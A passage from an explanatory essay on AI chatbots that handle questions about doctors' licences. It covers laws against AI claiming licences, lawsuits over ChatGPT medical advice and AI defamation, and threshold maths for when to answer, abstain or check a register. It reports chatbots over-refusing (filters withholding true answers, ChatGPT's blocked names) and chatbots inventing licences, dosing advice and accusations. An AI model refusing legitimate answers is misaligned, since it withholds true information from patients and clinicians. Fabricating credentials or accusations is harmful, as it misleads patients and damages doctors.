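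On-screen notices don't interfere with fiction, which is probably why companies prefer them. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she was not convinced that users take them in. The Consumer Federation of America found that the warnings on both platforms disappeared as the conversation went on, a fault that a notice kept beside the character's name would at least avoid. Such a notice makes sense as an addition to the fixed rule, the only one of these remedies that can treat a patient and a novelist differently.

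### The law in late 2026

The law that fits these cases most closely is California's AB 489, in force since January 2026. It extends existing bans on falsely implying a healthcare licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers both a system's advertising and what the system does, and it prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it. Because the law concerns care and advice offered through the AI, it probably allows a doctor in a short story, but a character like Emilie would be hard to defend.

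Other states have restricted the service itself. By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). These bans cover different conduct from bans on false licences. A chatbot that offers therapy while openly describing itself as software may break a therapy ban without claiming any credentials, while one posing as a neurosurgeon may claim several without offering therapy.

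Under New York's bill S7263A, a company could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, which is the defence Character.AI relies on. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026, and Dechert reported that it was then waiting for action in the Assembly. In March, Pennsylvania's senate passed a bill that would instead require frequent reminders that the user is not talking to a person. A House committee had not voted on that bill by June.

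OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also faces lawsuits over medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported in October 2026 on a suit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State. Rosenthal says that ChatGPT helped choose medications and gave dosing instructions, and that he was hospitalized for mental health problems soon after. The suit alleges a breach of California law. The hospital stay was in 2025, before AB 489 took effect. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a separate California suit, in which a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, delayed treatment until the pastor had a massive pulmonary embolism.

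Both suits, as reported, are based on the advice rather than on an invented licence. ChatGPT did not claim to be licensed in White's test or in one that the Consumer Federation of America ran a year earlier. A model that always answers truthfully about its credentials could still recommend a dangerous dose, and most remedies for false licence claims would not prevent that.

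## The cost of false refusals and when a lookup is worth making

A chatbot asked about its own medical licence should always deny having one. Questions about whether a named doctor is licensed are harder, because the doctor may be, and withholding a true fact does harm too.

### When to answer

The threshold rule for training rewards also works for a chatbot in use. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining costs a points. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering is better when

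p > (c − a) ÷ (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and abstaining scores 0, the system should answer when it is more than 90% sure. If abstaining loses 1 point, the threshold falls to 80%.

Abstaining gives up the point that a correct answer would have earned, even when a is zero. The variable a measures any further harm, such as a patient turning to a less careful source. It can also be negative. If the chatbot links to the Ohio directory and most patients then use it, abstaining might be worth half a point, which would raise the threshold for answering to 95%.

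Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use the same idea to stop a model partway through an answer. A small network reads the model's internal state at each token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. When the estimate falls below the value of a fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model, the system abstains. For a question about a licence, the fallback would be looking it up in the register.

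The grading rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 is the case where a is zero. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. Putting that penalty in place of c gives a threshold of exactly t, so a penalty of 9 goes with 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.)

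They want each test question to state the confidence threshold for answering. One model could then do best at every threshold, whereas if the penalty for errors is hidden, which model does best depends on the penalty. A developer could likewise set a threshold for each kind of claim in a chatbot's instructions. For example, wrongly calling a doctor unlicensed may lead to a lawsuit. If that error loses 49 points and abstaining loses 1, the chatbot should be at least 98% sure before it makes the claim.

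### Adding a lookup

A lookup gives the system a third option. Let k be its price, s the chance that it settles the question, and e the chance that the result is wrong when it appears to settle it. If the lookup settles nothing, the system falls back on the better of answering from memory and abstaining. Call the value of that choice B, which is the larger of p − c(1 − p) and −a. The lookup beats both alternatives when

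k < s × [1 − e(1 + c) − B]

The table gives the largest penalty a lookup can carry and still be worth making, when a wrong answer has a penalty of 9 and abstaining has a penalty of 1. The loose lookup uses the rates from the Connecticut matching study, where 95% of clinicians were found and 7% of the matches were wrong. The strict lookup is hypothetical. It requires one more detail to match, so it settles only 85% of questions but is wrong 1% of the time.

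| Confidence from memory | Best choice without a lookup | Highest price, loose lookup | Highest price, strict lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Abstain | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| 80% | Either | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| 90% | Answer | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 95% | Answer | Not worth making | 0.34 |
| 99% | Answer | Not worth making | Not worth making |

When the model's confidence is low, a good lookup is worth more than a correct answer because it also avoids the penalty for abstaining. The strict lookup is worth more than the loose one, although it settles fewer questions. When the model is 95% confident, the loose lookup would do harm even if it took no time or money, because it is wrong more often than the model.

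These figures somewhat understate how well the loose lookup performs. Most licences are active, so a system that picks the wrong doctor will often report the right status by luck. The formula also treats an inconclusive lookup as uninformative. That is reasonable when the register is offline, but a "no match" result does lower the chance that a claim is true.

A model should rarely be 99% sure of a medical licence's status. Ohio licences last two years, so about half of doctors come up for renewal in any year. If 4% of those doctors renew late or not at all, even a model with a perfect memory of last year's register would be wrong about 2% of the time. At 98% confidence, the strict lookup is still worth 0.085 points, which likely outweighs the effort of querying a free register.

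Suppose a correct answer is worth $10 to a patient. When the model is at most 80% sure, the strict lookup is worth up to about $16. A $20 degree check would be too expensive for this patient, but not for a hospital that would lose thousands of dollars by hiring the wrong person.

The calculation assumes that the system abstains when it should. Kalai and colleagues warn that a system with search is still rewarded for guessing when the search doesn't find the answer.

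### How many true answers cautious systems withhold

In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) combined two safeguards. The first was an instruction to the model to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The second was separate software that scored each answer and blocked those with low scores. The score depended on whether three attempts agreed, whether rephrasing the question changed the answer, and how many of the answer's words appeared in the supplied text.

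With both safeguards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no unsupported answers, but each declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The instruction caused these refusals. On its own, the gate let every answerable question through, but it also let through 70% of the answers to questions whose two sources contradicted each other. The models had picked one source and repeated it consistently, which the gate counted as support. A federal record and a state register could easily disagree about Dr A.

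The mix of questions also favoured caution. Abstaining was correct for 40 of the 50, so a program that refused every question would have scored 80%. The gate alone scored 80% with GPT-4o-mini and 76% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* has better numbers, from 2,000 trivia questions. Qwen3-14B answered each question, and three filters determined whether to show the answer. One used the model's estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Another adjusted that estimate to fit the model's actual success rate on other questions. The third used a selector, a copy of the model trained to recognise correct answers. The results below are averages over two required confidence levels, 65% and 85%.

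| Filter, per 100 questions | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 45.7 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| Adjusted estimate | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

Per 100 questions, the selector showed about as many wrong answers as the adjusted estimate and nearly 11 more correct ones. It still withheld at least 19 correct answers, more than 40% of those the model had written. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, which a strict threshold ought to withhold. The adjusted estimate was far too cautious at the 85% level, where it showed two answers out of 2,000.

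On a second set of questions, the selector did slightly worse than a system that always abstains, and 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong. Strict marking was part of the reason, and after a person reviewed a sample of the answers, the gap between the two systems was too small to rule out chance. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on a confidence score tuned on trivia for questions about licences.

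Heavy refusal can look like a success when accuracy is measured only on the answers shown, because that figure leaves out the correct answers withheld. Davidov and colleagues raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a small model, on hard maths problems from 16% to 64% by declining 90% of them. Per 100 problems, wrong answers fell from 84 to about 4, but correct ones also fell, from 16 to about 6. For a Qwen model, accuracy rose from 43% to 91% while correct answers per 100 problems fell from 43 to 9. Losing that many correct answers to avoid wrong ones may be a good trade in medicine.

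We have less evidence on how people react to refusals and hedged answers. In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared several ways to turn down a request. Participants found a brief, unexplained refusal more frustrating and less useful than the others, and they generally liked replies that pointed them to something else. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Neither experiment followed people after a refusal to see whether they checked an official source, asked a worse one or gave up, so we can still only guess how much harm abstaining does.

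### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found that several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the name worked again within days. The other names were still blocked then, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether or when it lifted those blocks.

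Two of the names had a likely explanation. ChatGPT had described Hood, an Australian mayor who helped expose a bribery scandal, as one of the guilty parties, and he threatened to sue in 2023. It had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, a law professor, and cited a nonexistent newspaper article.

Using a name filter means treating a wrong answer as infinitely harmful, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 100%. The filter blocks the false accusation, but also every true sentence about that person and everyone else with the same name. For example, while ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, a teacher with a student of that name could not have used it to sort the class register.

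If a company blocked Dr A's name in its chatbot after a complaint about an invented suspension, patients could no longer learn from the chatbot that Dr A's licence was active, or ask about other doctors with the same name. A narrower filter would protect Dr A by holding back only statements about discipline until the software had matched them to a register entry with Dr A's licence number.

### Who bears the cost

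An overall rate of false refusals can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a system checks the genuine degrees of 1,000 doctors and confirms 90% of the 750 who trained in the United States and 50% of the 250 who trained abroad. It wrongly refuses to confirm 75 American degrees and 125 foreign ones. The overall rate is 20%, but foreign-trained doctors receive 62.5% of the refusals while making up a quarter of the group. About a quarter of doctors practising in the United States did train abroad, but the 50% is invented, and no published test seems to have measured the real figure for this group or any of the others below.

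| Who is affected | Why a lookup may fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians trained abroad | The US accreditation database omits foreign schools | Report the state licence, which is in the same register as everyone else's |
| Graduates of small colleges | The college may not use the Clearinghouse, and few web pages mention it | Check the college's accreditation and give the registrar's contact details |
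| People with common names | The register returns several candidates | Ask for a town or a licence number |
| Clinicians in countries without open registers | There is nothing to query | Name the authority that could confirm the licence |

People in some groups are more likely to share a name. About one in five South Koreans has the surname Kim, so a system that abstains whenever two records match will abstain more often for Korean doctors than for most others. Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet cause a similar problem.

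User ratings are unlikely to reveal this harm. A patient who hears that the system can't confirm Dr A's credentials may book with Dr B instead. The patient loses little, but Dr A loses a booking and never learns why. Clinicians as a whole may also lose little, because Dr B gains the booking, but the losses fall repeatedly on the same people.

Suppose a refusal loses the patient 0.5 points and Dr A another 2. A developer who counts only the patient's loss will set the confidence threshold for answering at 85%. Counting both losses lowers it to 65%, which allows more guessing, but it is usually better to have the model search harder. At low confidence, counting Dr A's loss raises the value of the strict lookup from 1.19 to 2.89 points, enough to justify a second search or a question to the patient.

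### Liability for false statements

Companies have a legal reason to be very careful with statements that harm a reputation. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house and its subsidiary an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. When users typed the name of the publisher's shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices.

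The system had confused the publishers with unrelated firms. None of the linked pages connected them, and the page listed as the first source did not mention the publishers. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, not just a search result, so Google was directly liable. Google argued that users could check the links. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. It did not decide whether a company has to check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the text with its sources.

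Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling against Google may not last, because the company announced an appeal (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). The judgment is dated 28 May, although Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, gives 12 June. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. That court thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The two rulings differ on whose statement a summary is, but they can coexist because the cases involved different areas of law.

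A chatbot that merged two doctors' records and reported the wrong doctor as suspended would repeat the error in the Munich case. If its software had saved the register entry, the company could respond to a complaint within minutes by making the comparison that the court expected. A doctor could also use EU data protection law to demand the correction of inaccurate personal data, a remedy the publishers lacked because that law protects only natural persons.

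American courts have not settled the question. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case in July. The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because in Delaware a complaint survives if success is conceivable, and the judge took no position on whether the claims are viable. For the purposes of the motion, Google had accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false statements but dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

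A public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Most clinicians are not public figures and would usually need to show only negligence, so a doctor falsely described as suspended might have an easier case than Starbuck.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, is suing Google over a false claim about the company. Customers cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe the firm had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The firm put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had asked too late to move the case out of state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

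In an earlier case, decided in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. OpenAI's case was stronger because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. The Munich court gave much less weight to a reader's ability to check.

All these cases concern false statements. Hardly anyone can sue because a chatbot left out something true, so liability pushes companies towards refusing too much. Techdirt suggests that some AI companies might withdraw from places that follow the Munich ruling. Users there would then lose those companies' true answers as well as the false ones.

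### What limits the number of lookups

Whether a lookup is worth making depends most on coverage. If no register the system may use contains the fact, s is zero and a lookup isn't worth making at any price. A chatbot can usually look up an American doctor's licence, but it often can't look up a degree, and for past jobs there is generally no register. Fees and contract terms rule out some registers that do exist.

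Whether a lookup is worth making also depends on how long it takes. Most patients will wait a few seconds for a state board's reply, but not several days for a foreign university's. When a reply would take days, the chatbot can explain how to request the record and answer the rest of the question immediately.

When a register limits queries, each lookup also uses up a query that could have gone to another question. Suppose a register allows 1,000 queries a day and a chatbot receives 3,000 licence questions. The model is 80% sure of its answers to a third of them, 90% sure of another third and 98% sure of the rest. Using all the strict lookups on the 80% group would gain 1,615 points, while spreading them at random would gain about 822. Prioritising this way only works if the model's confidence is reliable, which the trivia results give some reason to doubt. Storing recent entries would let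 the chatbot check more answers within the limit, but it could miss a new suspension.

Privacy need not prevent a lookup, because professional registers are mostly public and the query needs only the clinician's details. The user's identity is more sensitive, because a log that links them to a search for an addiction psychiatrist reveals something about their health. The company can keep the register's reply as evidence and delete the record of who asked.

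### Strict verification or stated uncertainty

Under strict verification, a chatbot states a credential only if a suitable register confirms it. The main argument for this is that a check often takes little effort and a model's own confidence is a poor substitute. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, British fact checkers at Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both errors could easily happen with licences, which expire and differ by state.

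The argument against strict verification is that registers have gaps, and each gap leads to a refusal. A doctor who trained at a college that has since closed, in a country with no open register, could never get confirmation, even with a genuine degree. A patient asking about that doctor would also lose evidence that might be useful, such as a hospital's account of where the doctor trained.

When the chatbot states its uncertainty, it passes on that evidence and explains its limits. A percentage is a poor way to do this because the confidence estimate behind "I'm 85% sure" may not be reliable for licences, and the patient can't check it. Naming the source works better: "The hospital's website says Dr A trained at University B. I couldn't confirm this with the university." Both sentences are true even if the website is wrong, although some readers will overlook the second.

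The chatbot should confirm licence numbers, licence status and disciplinary orders in a register before stating them, because a register usually settles them and errors can do serious harm. It often can't look up degrees, fellowships and past posts, so it should state its uncertainty about those. It should not treat accusations the same way, because "Dr A may have been suspended" would do much the same damage as "Dr A was suspended". Without a matching entry from the board, it should say neither.
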